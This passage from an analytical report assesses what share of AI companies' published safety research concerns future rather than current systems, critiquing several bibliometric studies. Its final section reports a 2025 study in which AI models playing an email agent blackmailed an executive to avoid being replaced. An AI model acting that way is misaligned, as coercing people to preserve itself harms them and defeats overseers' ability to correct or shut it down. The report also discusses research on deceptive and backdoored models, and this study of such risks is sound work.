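|---:|---:|---:|
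| 0 of 31 | 11% | 35% |
| 8 of 31 | 21% | 45% |
| 16 of 31 | 31% | 55% |
| 23 of 31 | 40% | 64% |
| 31 of 31 | 50% | 74% |

Even with every other category settled, the future-system share could vary by 39 percentage points depending on how these 31 papers are sorted. Sorting them one by one would narrow the estimate more than doing the same for any other category. The 19 interpretability papers should come next.

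### Missing papers compared with category choice

The first version of the mapping had 61 papers, and the corrected version added 19. Under the narrowest rule, which counts three categories, six of the original 61 papers qualified, and the correction lowered the share by 2.3 points, from 9.8 to 7.5 per cent. Under the rule that also counts honest AI and interpretability, 25 of the 61 qualified, and the correction lowered the share by 6 points, from 41 to 35 per cent. Switching between these two rules changes the share much more, by 27.5 points in the corrected set.

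Both shares fell because the correction added few papers to the categories they include. The three narrowest categories had six papers both before and after the correction. Honest AI and interpretability together gained three, and the other 16 added papers went to other categories. The first search had evidently missed some kinds of research more than others, so the early shares for future systems were somewhat too high under both rules.

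Later omissions appear to have a similarly modest effect. Conmy listed up to five missing interpretability papers from Google DeepMind. Adding all five would raise the 35 per cent figure to 39 per cent and lower the 7.5 per cent figure to 7.1 per cent. Missing papers alone could raise the narrowest share from 7.5 to 35 per cent only if the search had overlooked 34 papers, all in the three narrowest categories. Reaching 74 per cent would require 202 such papers, which is hard to believe when the set contains 80.

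This comparison covers only papers that Delaney and colleagues meant to include. The research they deliberately excluded could matter far more, since much of it concerns privacy, stereotypes and other problems with current models. If the companies had published another 80 safety papers of that kind, every share in the first table would halve, and the highest would be 42.5 per cent. The figure of 80 is illustrative, because the mapping does not count the excluded work. Among the papers it does count, the choice of categories is by far the larger source of uncertainty.

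### Single papers, second coders and a "both" category

The set contains 80 papers, so reclassifying one changes the share by 1.25 percentage points. That is a sixth of the narrowest estimate, which would rise from 7.5 to 8.75 per cent with seven papers instead of six. A difference of one or two points between companies or periods could therefore result from how someone read a single abstract.

Some doubtful labels don't affect the share. Moving Denison and colleagues' paper from power-seeking to model organisms would leave the share unchanged, because every row of the first table includes both categories. According to Conmy, the automated labels listed "Discovering Agents" under interpretability, but Delaney and colleagues finally chose safety by design. That choice affects the share under the narrowest rule, which includes safety by design but not interpretability.

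If two people sorted the papers without seeing each other's answers or a language model's suggestions, their disagreements would show how often such choices are open to dispute and which parts of the rule need clearer wording. If they disagreed about ten papers, the share could vary by as much as 12.5 points, even if they accepted the same rule.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one group is small. If two people each put six of the 80 papers in the future-system group at random, they would still agree on about 86 per cent of the papers on average, almost entirely because both left most papers out of that group. A published comparison should therefore include a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

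A second coder would not help much with a paper that concerns both current models and future systems. If the form allows only one answer, two careful people may choose differently even though they understand the paper in the same way. Allowing "both" would record their shared view and produce a range instead of a single share. For example, if 20 of 80 papers concerned only future systems and another 15 concerned both, the share would be 25 per cent on the strict count and 44 per cent on the inclusive one. That gap would consist of papers that do concern both, whereas the gap between 7.5 and 85 per cent comes largely from treating every paper in a mixed category as if it were alike.

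## The 2025 study of research before and after deployment

Delaney and colleagues left out research on repairing systems already in use, so their 80 papers don't show how much of it the companies publish. Strauss, Moure and colleagues included it in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). Two of them, the economist Ilan Strauss and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, run the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, which campaigns for more openness about the commercial use of AI. The study compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. The team collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and kept 1,178 as research on safety and reliability.

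The 2025 study focuses on what happens after release. It argues that a model can behave differently in use than in the laboratory, partly because its surroundings change. For example, ChatGPT has safeguards that may be missing when another business builds its own product on the same model. The study found almost no published research on how well such businesses add their own safeguards. AI developers have detailed records of how people use their models, while outside researchers mostly depend on press reports and a few released chat logs.

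Strauss and colleagues treat alignment and testing as work done before deployment, and they conclude that the companies' research increasingly concentrates on these areas. They blame both commercial motives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Their data don't show, however, that the companies mostly study future systems.

### Two filters and a language model

Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" (the type of network behind most language models) and "foundation model". A safety paper about robots or game-playing agents would be included only if it used one of these terms. The exceptions were Anthropic and OpenAI, for which they also gathered papers from the companies' websites and counted all the research there, including research blog posts,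 as generative AI. They left out system cards and product announcements.

They then searched for safety research using a list of 23 words and phrases. Some, like "alignment" and "oversight", are fairly specific, but others, such as "evaluation", "testing", "control" and "risk", are common throughout machine learning. A paper comparing two translation systems could qualify because it contained the word "evaluation". About half the papers passed this keyword filter, and a language model then rejected roughly two-thirds of those.

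The list has no entry for deception, sycophancy, persuasion, misinformation or hallucination (a model's invention of false information). Papers on these subjects reached the language model only if they also contained a listed word. Many probably did, but Strauss and colleagues consider several of these subjects neglected, so the filter may have removed some of the research they were looking for.

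Of the 1,178 remaining papers, 383 came from companies and 795 from universities. The two counts add up exactly to the total, even though a paper written jointly by a company and a university belongs in both groups. Strauss and colleagues say there was surprisingly little joint work, but not that there was none. Either they assigned each joint paper to one group, or the total counts some papers twice.

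### Fractional authorship

Strauss and colleagues base most of their results on fractional authorship, which credits each institution with a share of a paper equal to its share of the authors. Suppose a paper has two authors from OpenAI, one from Stanford and one from a hospital outside the sample. OpenAI receives half the paper and half its citations, and Stanford receives a quarter of each. The hospital's quarter is not counted. If the hospital author also had a post at Stanford, that author would count as Stanford's, because the researchers favor the institutions they track.

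Under the rule that Delaney and colleagues used, OpenAI would get either the whole of this paper or none of it.

Counting by fractional authorship reduces the companies' safety papers from 383 to 255, so on average company employees made up about two-thirds of the authors. The universities' papers fall further, from 795 to 438. This method credits work more fairly when a paper has dozens of authors, although it gives someone who ran one experiment the same credit as someone who led the project.

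Counting by fractional authorship could also change the share of research that concerns future systems. Suppose a company publishes one paper on a current model, written only by its own staff, and contributes one of the four authors to a paper on future systems. Counting whole papers gives a future-system share of 50 per cent, while fractional authorship gives 0.25 out of 1.25, or 20 per cent. If companies tend to do one kind of research in-house and the other with outsiders, the two methods will give different estimates of their priorities even when everyone agrees on how to sort each paper.

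### The eight categories

A language model sorted each paper into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. The table ranks the categories for the five companies over the whole period, with both rankings adjusted for authorship.

| Category | What the definition covers | Rank by papers | Rank by citations |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Testing and evaluation | Benchmarks, audits and tests of abilities, risks and flaws | 1 | 1 |
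| Alignment (pre-deployment) | Making systems helpful and harmless; deception, power-seeking and reward hacking | 2 | 2 |
| Privacy and security | Attacks, misuse, privacy violations and theft of models | 3 | 5 |
| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining how models behave and reach decisions | 4 | 4 |
| Ethics and bias | Unfair treatment and harm to marginalised groups | 5 | 3 |
| Post-deployment risks and model traits | Effects of products in use, including addictiveness, persuasion and sycophancy | 6 | 6 |
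| Policy and governance | Laws, standards and corporate disclosure | 7 | 7 |
| Multi-agent and agentic safety | Failures of autonomous systems and of several systems interacting | 8 | 8 |

Testing and alignment lead on both measures. Strauss and colleagues also compare 2020–2022 with 2023 to March 2025. They report that research in these two categories accelerated markedly, while policy and post-deployment risks remained low priorities throughout. The comparison uses numbers of papers, not shares, and it spans the years in which language models became the main subject of AI research, so a category could grow quickly without taking up more of the total. The later period is also shorter, at 27 months against 36, so equal numbers would mean a faster rate of publication. Strauss and colleagues would need each category's share in both periods to show that research is increasingly concentrated.

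One of the study's main claims, that only universities now pay attention to ethics and bias, goes further than the rankings support. In the companies' research, ethics and bias ranked fifth of the eight categories by number of papers and third by citations. The claim can be true only of the most recent work, if at all.

The figures for corporate research here mostly reflect Google and Microsoft. After adjustment, Google has 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers on generative AI, or 63 per cent, and Microsoft has 24 per cent. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have just over 60 papers each. The figure for Google DeepMind includes the rest of Google, which Delaney and colleagues left out, and Microsoft isn't among the four frontier developers covered in this report. Anthropic and OpenAI publish relatively more safety papers, so the proportions among those papers alone will differ, but the corporate totals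 are still a poor guide to either company's research.

### The 4 per cent figure

The study's best-known result is that only 4 per cent of company papers deal with high-stakes areas such as medicine, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6 per cent of university papers. Strauss and colleagues got these figures from a separate word search, not from the eight categories. They searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative-AI papers, including those not about safety. The last column below appears to give the percentage of matching papers, from companies and universities together, that had also passed the safety filter.

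| Topic | Examples of search terms | Company papers | Also classed as safety |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors | 24 | 55% |
| Medicine | hospital, clinician | 9 | 26% |
| Finance | finance, financial | 9 | 18% |
| Misinformation | misinformation, phishing, spam | 8 | 38% |
| Disclosure | model cards, audits | 7 | 85% |
| Behaviour | sycophancy, persuasion, reward hacking | 6 | 38% |
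| Commerce | advertisements, marketing, hiring | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 2 | 94% |

Strauss and colleagues count 67 company papers in total, slightly less than the sum of the rows, presumably because some papers match more than one topic. They divide this by all 1,527 company papers on generative AI to get 4.4 per cent. But by their own classification, at least 1,272 of those papers are not safety research. Most are about building or using generative AI, and there is no reason to expect them to study misinformation or lawsuits.

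Dividing by the 255 safety papers instead gives 26 per cent, which is also wrong because many of the 67 are not safety papers either. Only 18 per cent of the finance papers passed the safety filter. If the percentages in the last column also hold for company papers, about 30 of the 67 are safety research, or about 12 per cent of the companies' safety output. This is a rough estimate from small numbers, but it is nearly three times the published figure.

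*We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's blog post summarising the results, makes a stronger claim from the 4 per cent. It says that the other 96 per cent of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before a product reaches the market. The working paper provides no basis for this, because the 96 per cent is everything the keyword search didn't match, and most of it isn't safety research.

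The search is also a doubtful way to find research on deployment, because none of its terms refers to deployment. "Reward hacking", for instance, is a search term for behavioural risks, but it also appears in the definition of the alignment category, which is explicitly pre-deployment. The same paper can therefore count as pre-deployment research in one analysis and as attention to deployment risks in the other. Strauss and colleagues' examples of behavioural research include "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities" (2024), in which Phuong and colleagues tested models for abilities such as persuasion and spreading by themselves. This work is closer to a safety evaluation before release than to a study of a product in use.

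The search can also miss research that does concern deployed systems. Clio is an Anthropic tool for studying how people use Claude, the company's chatbot, without exposing their private conversations. The title of the 2024 paper on Clio includes the phrase "real-world AI use" but none of the search terms, so the paper would count only if its abstract contained one.

Some narrower findings are more persuasive. Strauss and colleagues found no paper in their sample on addiction to AI products or on the relationships people form with them, even though families were already suing Character.ai over chatbots that had allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. They found only four papers on moderation and filtering. Judging by the titles, two are about screening adverts at Google, one is about bots and moderators in open-source software projects, and one is about helping people judge toxic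 posts. None seems to be about chatbot filters. A keyword search can easily miss papers, but it is unlikely to have missed a large body of published company research on such filters.

### Why pre-deployment research need not concern future systems

The deployment line concerns timing and the future-system line concerns the failure, so the two can combine in any way, as these examples show.

| | Current-model problem | Future-system problem |
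|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | Training a new model to invent fewer facts than the model customers already use | Training a model to deceive, to see whether safety training removes the deception |
| **After deployment** | Measuring how often a released chatbot flatters its users | Watching a released model for a failure so far seen only in experiments |

Strauss and colleagues define alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human values and intentions, which includes making them functional and helpful, and they put deception and power-seeking in the same category. The category therefore includes both examples in the first row, InstructGPT because it made a product follow instructions better and "Sleeper Agents" because it is about deception. By the two questions set out earlier, InstructGPT is current-model research on the stricter reading, and "Sleeper Agents" is future-system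 research.

Of the 80 papers from 2024, 38 are in four categories that the definition of alignment would mostly cover: human feedback, power-seeking, honest AI and model organisms. The case for counting papers as research on future systems is strong only for the four on power-seeking and model organisms, which make up 11 per cent of this group. Counting all the papers on human feedback and honesty as well would raise the share to 100 per cent. A reader can't tell from an alignment total alone where in that range the companies' work falls.

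Testing has the same problem, and it may not be mainly pre-deployment work, as the conclusion implies it is. Strauss and colleagues had two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, look through the testing papers for work that dealt substantively with issues after release. They found that around 15 to 35 per cent did, with no great difference between companies and universities. The range is unreliable because both models left many papers unsorted, and Claude assigned most of these to the pre-deployment side only when pressed. It is still the study's most direct measurement of the split between work before and after deployment, and it is hard to reconcile with the blog post's 96 per cent. If testing made up 30 per cent of the companies' safety papers, for example, post-deployment testing papers would be between 4.5 and 10.5 per cent of the total, before counting the post-deployment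 category itself.

Sycophancy shows why the distinction matters. The definition of post-deployment risks lists sycophancy, yet the classifier put several papers on it under alignment and other categories. That was a mistake under the definition, but an understandable one, since researchers can study sycophancy in a laboratory and try to remove it before release. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in spring 2025, users complained that it agreed with almost anything they said. As the AI Disclosures Project points out, OpenAI admitted in its own review that it had no specific deployment evaluations for sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had described the problem in 2023, so OpenAI had warning of it. A higher share of research on current models would not necessarily have helped if the tests never became part of the release process.

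### Gaps in the data, and the journal version

The sources of papers differed by company. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so its papers came from the company's website or from data collected by Delaney and colleagues. Strauss and colleagues did not search Meta's website, and they acknowledge that this probably makes the companies' influence look smaller than it is. Their adjusted total of 64 generative-AI papers from Meta in more than five years, compared with 369 from Microsoft, looks far too low for a company with a large research laboratory. For Google, they relied on OpenAlex and left out the DeepMind papers that Delaney and colleagues had gathered.

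The sample also omits the best-known alignment paper, the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, though it includes an early announcement of InstructGPT. The paper had about 13,000 citations, all of which would count toward OpenAI under fractional authorship. The study credits OpenAI with 17,709 citations for all its generative-AI research, so including the paper would have raised that total by nearly three-quarters. It would probably also have put alignment ahead of testing in the ranking by citations. The ranking by number of papers would hardly change, which is a good reason to prefer that ranking.

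Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm those of Delaney and colleagues. But they reused some of the same data for Anthropic and OpenAI, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate searches. The earlier study also could not have shown a shift away from deployed systems, because it excluded research on repairing them.

The row labelled "All Generative AI" must exclude safety papers. It lists 2,157 company papers before adjustment and 1,272 after, but the adjusted total given elsewhere is 1,527, and the difference is exactly the 255 safety papers. Safety therefore made up 17 per cent of the companies' adjusted output, not the 20 per cent a reader would calculate by taking the label literally. Other errors have no such explanation. For instance, the number of university papers on medicine is 57 in the text and 53 in the table.

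The study is inconsistent about which language model sorted the papers. The main description of the method names OpenAI's o3-mini for both the safety check and the categories, but the appendix names "GPT o4-mini" for the safety check, and the chart notes name GPT 4o-mini for the categories. Anyone repeating the work would need to know which to use. The description of the method also mentions no comparison with human labels, so there is no error rate for either step. The abstract was missing for 92 papers, so the classifier had little more than their titles to go on.

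*Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed version of the study, published in the journal *IEEE Access*. Its abstract gives the same main findings, the same totals of 9,439 and 1,178 papers, and the same period, which ends in March 2025. The papers on Meta's website are probably still missing, because adding them would almost certainly have changed those totals. The 1,178 papers are now described as "risk and reliability" research instead of "safety and reliability", which is a better name for a set that ranges from performance benchmarks to copyright.

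## Counts made with language models in 2026

Strauss and colleagues used language models only on papers that had already passed a keyword search. In three counts from 2026, a language model judged every title or abstract, without a keyword search. One count covers publications on the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other two cover whole conferences. All three mainly measure how much research is about safety. The conference counts also sort the safety papers by topic, which allows a rough estimate of how much of the field's safety research concerns future systems, but not of how much of the companies' does.

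### Safety as a share of what the companies publish

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Finke collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He used Gemini-Flash-3, a Google model, to estimate from each title how likely the post or paper was to be about safety, capabilities or something else.

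Finke then rounded each title's probability of being about safety to a yes or a no, so a title at 60 per cent counted in full and one at 40 per cent didn't count. If Gemini gave ten titles 40 per cent each, and its estimates were accurate, about four of them would be about safety, but the count would be zero. A title could also be rounded to a no when safety was the most likely of the three subjects, at 45 per cent against 30 and 25. Adding up the probabilities would have avoided this.

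Finally, he fitted a curve to each company's results, which gave a trend for each rather than a single percentage. The share of publications about safety fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind, from a lower level. The fall at Anthropic surprised him most. He concluded that its reputation as the safety company came mostly from 2023, and that people looking only at recent output might rank it equal with OpenAI.

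The numbers are small for conclusions of that kind. OpenAI's 59 posts span ten years, or about six a year, so a single post can move a year's share by about 17 percentage points. When Finke posted the study to LessWrong, he added that the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or almost overlapped. These were 90 per cent intervals, and the more usual 95 per cent intervals would have been wider.

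### Missing posts and unlike units

A reader of the LessWrong version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* gave a good reason to doubt the Anthropic trend. Many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website for alignment research, which Finke's program seemed to have skipped. The reader had Claude list examples, and it named 15, including one announcement of a fellowship programme. Several date from 2025, so leaving them out would lower the most recent part of the curve. If 40 of the 86 collected posts were about safety, adding the 14 other posts on Claude's list would raise the overall share from 47 to 54 per cent, and the recent share by more. Finke replied that he would need to make a second version, and published Gemini's classifications so that others could check them.

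He had already suggested another explanation. Anthropic's safety research may have stayed the same while the people working on products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, began to publish more, which would lower the share.

Another commenter objected to the comparison with Google DeepMind, which does far more scientific research unrelated to chatbots than the other two companies. All three keep most of their research on improving language models private, but Google DeepMind has little reason to withhold its scientific work, so safety papers make up a smaller share of what it publishes. The commenter thought the important figure was the safety share of research on the most advanced language models, which could not be calculated from public data. Finke asked whether filtering the papers by topic would help, since he expected companies to publish successful results after perhaps six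 months. The commenter answered that they rarely publish such results.

This objection seems right. Excluding the science papers would make Google DeepMind's share more comparable with the other two, but all three shares would still leave out most capabilities work and would probably be too high as estimates of research effort.

The count also mixes different kinds of items. Google DeepMind's index lists papers whether or not anyone chose to promote them, while company blogs include only work that somebody decided to promote. A single post may cover a year's work by a large team or one small experiment. Finke acknowledged this as the biggest fault of his analysis. He thought the Google DeepMind figure came closest to how researchers actually divide their time, and that OpenAI set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic did. He suggested counting preprints instead and perhaps weighting them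 by the number of authors.

He also recommended the Future of Life Institute's index as a much better version of his study. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six areas, including current harms and existential safety. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta came fourth. But the grades don't measure what share of a company's research concerns future systems, because a small but excellent programme on those systems could earn a good grade for existential safety.

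### What a title leaves out

Some safety papers have titles that don't indicate their subject. The Anthropic posts missing from Finke's set include "Activation Oracles", "Subliminal Learning" and "Putting up Bumpers". A language model may classify a famous title correctly from its training data, but its label for a recent or obscure one is a guess. It may also misclassify titles with ambiguous words such as "alignment", which is also a term for fitting one image over another. Delaney and colleagues missed papers for a similar reason when they relied on title words in their search.

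A title can make a publication's topic clear without showing whether it concerns current or future systems. "Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques", another post on the reader's list, is obviously about dishonest AI, but it might concern chatbots that state falsehoods today, later systems that conceal their aims, or both. Few titles answer either of the two questions used here. Finke's count could therefore provide a list of safety publications to read, but not the share of them that concerns future systems.

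### Safety topics at the large conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers accepted by the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, except NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, classified each paper as safety, reliability, ethics or general capabilities, based on its title and abstract. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, in the safety category. The annual share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, so the totals mostly reflect recent research.

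Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, studied whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. They used two other DeepSeek models on 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, including the same three and others on AI, language processing and ethics. They found that none of their 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities in the title or abstract.

The next table uses the same method applied earlier to the companies' 80 papers. Agent foundations is theoretical work on what it means for a system to pursue goals. Scheming is a system's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. The percentages are calculated from the published topic counts.

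| Topics counted as future-system | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent foundations, control, model organisms, and scheming and deception | 75 (3%) | 56 (3%) |
| The above and scalable oversight | 239 (10%) | 169 (8%) |
| The above and dangerous-capability evaluations | 294 (13%) | 180 (8%) |
| The above and interpretability | 951 (41%) | 941 (43%) |
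| The above and alignment training | 1,408 (60%) | 1,339 (61%) |

Most of the range in both columns comes from interpretability and alignment training, which includes RLHF, much as it came from interpretability and human feedback in the 2024 mapping. The set of papers is almost 30 times as large, but the estimate is not much more precise because the uncertainty is about what the categories contain.

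Silva and Oduro give a lower figure than any in the table. They find only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, on what they class as the catastrophic risks that motivate the field, namely control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk. They think this is odd given the field's public warnings of catastrophe. The figure is probably too low as an estimate of research on future systems, because it leaves out agent foundations, model organisms and scalable oversight.

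Silva and Oduro also found that 37 per cent of the safety papers described no harm in their abstracts. Such papers would be hard to sort by the first of the two questions, whether people had already seen the failure. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. The other safety papers could still concern current models. A paper on tricking today's chatbots into giving dangerous instructions is about a current failure even if its abstract mentions nobody who was hurt, and Silva and Oduro did not count a general reference to "harmful content" as harm to people.

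### How far to trust the classifiers

The close agreement between the two columns is less impressive than it looks, because the counts share three conferences, both rely on DeepSeek models, and their categories have nearly the same names. The counts also differ a good deal on neighbouring categories. The first has 298 papers on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), whereas Silva and Oduro's has 127 and 422. Together, the two topics make up 25 per cent of the safety papers in each count, so the models evidently divided papers between them differently.

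For the three-conference count, the compilers revised their instructions to the model and published its reasoning on every paper, but their write-up gives no error rate. They wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk but left this out because language models did it badly and even human judgements could contradict each other.

Silva and Oduro checked their labels more thoroughly. One model screened every paper, and a second judged how central safety was to each candidate. They dropped papers that mentioned safety only in passing, which removed 990 of the 3,172 the first model had marked as safety. Gemma 4, a model from a different family, then repeated both steps on a sample. Its labels agreed well with the originals on which papers to keep after the first screening (Cohen's kappa 0.89) and on the broad topic group (0.83), but much less on whether safety was central enough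 (0.46). One of the researchers also labelled the papers on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the original labels in 96 of 131 cases. These checks would not have revealed errors that both sets of labels shared.

The definition of safety probably matters more than these errors. Silva and Oduro followed the narrow definition in the developers' safety frameworks, which centres on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller used a broader one that includes robustness and uncertainty. Silva and Oduro's newer set included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety. Silva and Oduro's first screening classed only 27 per cent of these as safety, with 31 per cent under reliability and 32 per cent under general machine learning. The two studies agreed on 81 per cent of ethics papers.

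Much of the reliability research concerns narrow or deployed models, so excluding it leaves fewer current-model papers in the set. The percentages in the table would be lower under the broader definition, which includes this research.

### Primary and any-affiliation attribution

The three-conference count also records which organisations contributed to the safety papers. A program searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for the names of selected organisations and funders. A language model then classified each name as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and chose as the primary organisation the one that seemed to have led the work.

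The three organisations with the most papers by primary organisation were MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, with 48; Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46; and Google DeepMind, with 42. Counting any affiliation gives Google DeepMind 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Other organisations therefore led 65 of Google DeepMind's 107 papers, or 61 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic each led at most 42 papers, since neither was in the top three, so other organisations led at least 32 of OpenAI's papers and nine of Anthropic's.

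The ranking also favours organisations that aren't companies. A fellowship programme could receive credit for a paper from the acknowledgements alone, and the compilers admit that their classifier was deliberately lenient with non-corporate organisations. It credited Mila with some papers that Mila members had only mentored or co-authored, but did not credit Google DeepMind or Anthropic on the same basis.

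The choice of rule could easily change a company's future-system share. Suppose eight (19 per cent) of the 42 papers that Google DeepMind led were about future systems. The future-system share of all 107 papers could then be anywhere from 7 to 68 per cent, depending on the other 65. The compilers don't break down topics by company, but their website lists every safety paper with the model's reasoning. The three companies have at most 232 papers between them, and fewer if some are joint work, so one person could read them all and apply the two questions to each.

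### Interpretability and agent foundations since 2020

Silva and Oduro also found that interpretability and closely related work fell from 56 to 33 per cent of safety papers between 2020 and 2025, and agent foundations fell from 18 to 1 per cent. Research on attacking, defending, testing and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. They link the change to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers new systems to attack and protect.

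Silva and Oduro found only 34 safety papers from 2020, so the 18 per cent share for agent foundations that year represents six papers. The 1 per cent share in 2025 represents about eight out of 1,282. Researchers published about as much on agent foundations in 2025 as in 2020, while the rest of the field grew enormously. Interpretability grew from 19 papers to more than 400, even though its share fell. Silva and Oduro mark the shares for years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable. The type of confidence interval they use elsewhere gives a range of about 8 to 34 per cent for six papers out of 34. Even 8 per cent is far above the 2025 share, so the relative decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

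The early interpretability figure is more doubtful. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. That is hard to reconcile with interpretability making up more than half the papers in 2020. The rules for borderline papers may explain part of the difference. Silva and Oduro include interpretability research on any model, however simple, if it gives general insight into how models work. But they count adversarial robustness research as safety only when it concerns language models or agents, and classify the same research on narrow image classifiers as reliability. In 2020, when language models were less common, this rule would have excluded much of the robustness work and raised interpretability's share.

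The shrinking share of agent foundations research, along with the growth of red-teaming and safeguards, suggests that the field as a whole has turned towards current models. The decline in agent foundations is clearer evidence than the decline in interpretability, because agent foundations has little to do with failures in existing products. The interpretability decline adds little, since those papers are hard to classify as current or future work. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some work on alignment training and red-teaming is meant for more capable systems.

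These trends are weak evidence about the frontier developers. Silva and Oduro don't divide their papers by company, and most safety papers at such conferences come from other organisations. In the three-conference count, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI appear on at most 10 per cent of the safety papers, and only about a quarter of the safety papers have a confirmed link to any of the tracked safety organisations or funders. Universities could account for the whole shift while the companies kept the same balance or moved the other way.

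Counts of conference papers also leave out preprints and blog posts, which are important outlets for the companies' research. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, another project from 2026, fills part of this gap with a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its creator began with about 350 papers, gathered some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read those it confidently judged to be about safety. The database depends on the choice of starting papers and still under-represents blog posts. It is meant for finding research and has no figures by company.

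### Which counts can give a future-system share

None of the 2026 counts gives a figure for Meta, but ETO's *AI safety* counts 124 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author from the company. ETO counts research as safety work if it aims to help AI systems do their job in everyday use without causing much harm. This definition is broad enough to include 93 articles from Robert Bosch, the engineering company. Many of Meta's articles probably concern products already in use, but the total doesn't show how many.

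The table compares the main counts. The ranges come from adding whole categories, so their ends are limits under different sorting rules, and their midpoints are not best estimates.

| Count | What it measures | Does it cover Meta? | Can it give a future-system share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Safety papers from three companies, by research approach | No | Yes, but only as a range of 7.5 to 85% |
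| Strauss and colleagues | Safety papers from five companies and six universities, by topic | Yes, probably with many papers missing | No, because its largest categories mix both kinds of problem |
| Finke | Safety as a share of publications on three companies' websites | No | No, unless someone reads and sorts the safety publications |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Safety papers at three conferences, by topic and organisation | Includes its papers, but gives no separate figure | For the field, 3 to 60%; for three companies, after sorting up to 232 papers |
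| Silva and Oduro | Safety and ethics papers at ten conferences, by topic | Includes its papers, but gives no separate figure | For the field only, 3 to 61% |
| ETO | Safety articles by organisation, on a broad definition | Yes, with 124 articles | No, because the company total has no breakdown by problem |

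## What the four developers published in 2025 and 2026

Individual papers show which failures the frontier developers' recent research addresses, which the 2026 counts do not. They also allow a rough test of the forecasts that Delaney and colleagues made at the end of their 2024 mapping. The works discussed below are only examples, so they can't be used to calculate the share of research that concerns future systems.

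### The 2024 forecasts

Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to remain small categories. Building model organisms means training models to misbehave, which may alarm the public and has little commercial benefit. If a successor to such a model causes an accident, a court may also hold the company liable because the research shows it knew about the danger. Only Anthropic, which had pioneered model organisms, seemed likely to continue this work anyway. Multi-agent safety would become more relevant as companies built more autonomous systems, but it is hard to assign blame when systems from several developers cause harm together. Safety by design offered no quick returns, and nobody had a well-researched alternative to deep learning.

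Delaney and colleagues expected modest growth in research on honesty, power-seeking, unlearning and control. More honest models would be better products, although companies might keep the research to themselves for that reason. Companies would have more reason to work on power-seeking if their systems became capable enough to engage in it. DeepMind had published several recent papers on unlearning, and the work suited the companies' incentives. Delaney and colleagues also expected AI to help with much more of the safety research. They mostly saw no reason for the four largest categories to shrink much.

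### Anthropic

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it calls agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent deliberately harms the organisation it works for. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers in a simulated office. Each model played "Alex", an AI that monitored a company's email and could send messages without anyone's approval. In the best-known version, the researchers told Alex to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was abandoning this aim, that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex later that day, and that Kyle was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did, though a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12 per cent.

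These rates come from a scenario designed to leave the model few alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. The researchers saw no misbehaviour when the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's. Fortune (2025) quoted them as saying the consistency across developers was a sign of "a more fundamental risk" from AI agents. The results do show that the problem isn't confined to one company, but "consistency" overstates the similarity of rates that ran from zero to 96 per cent.

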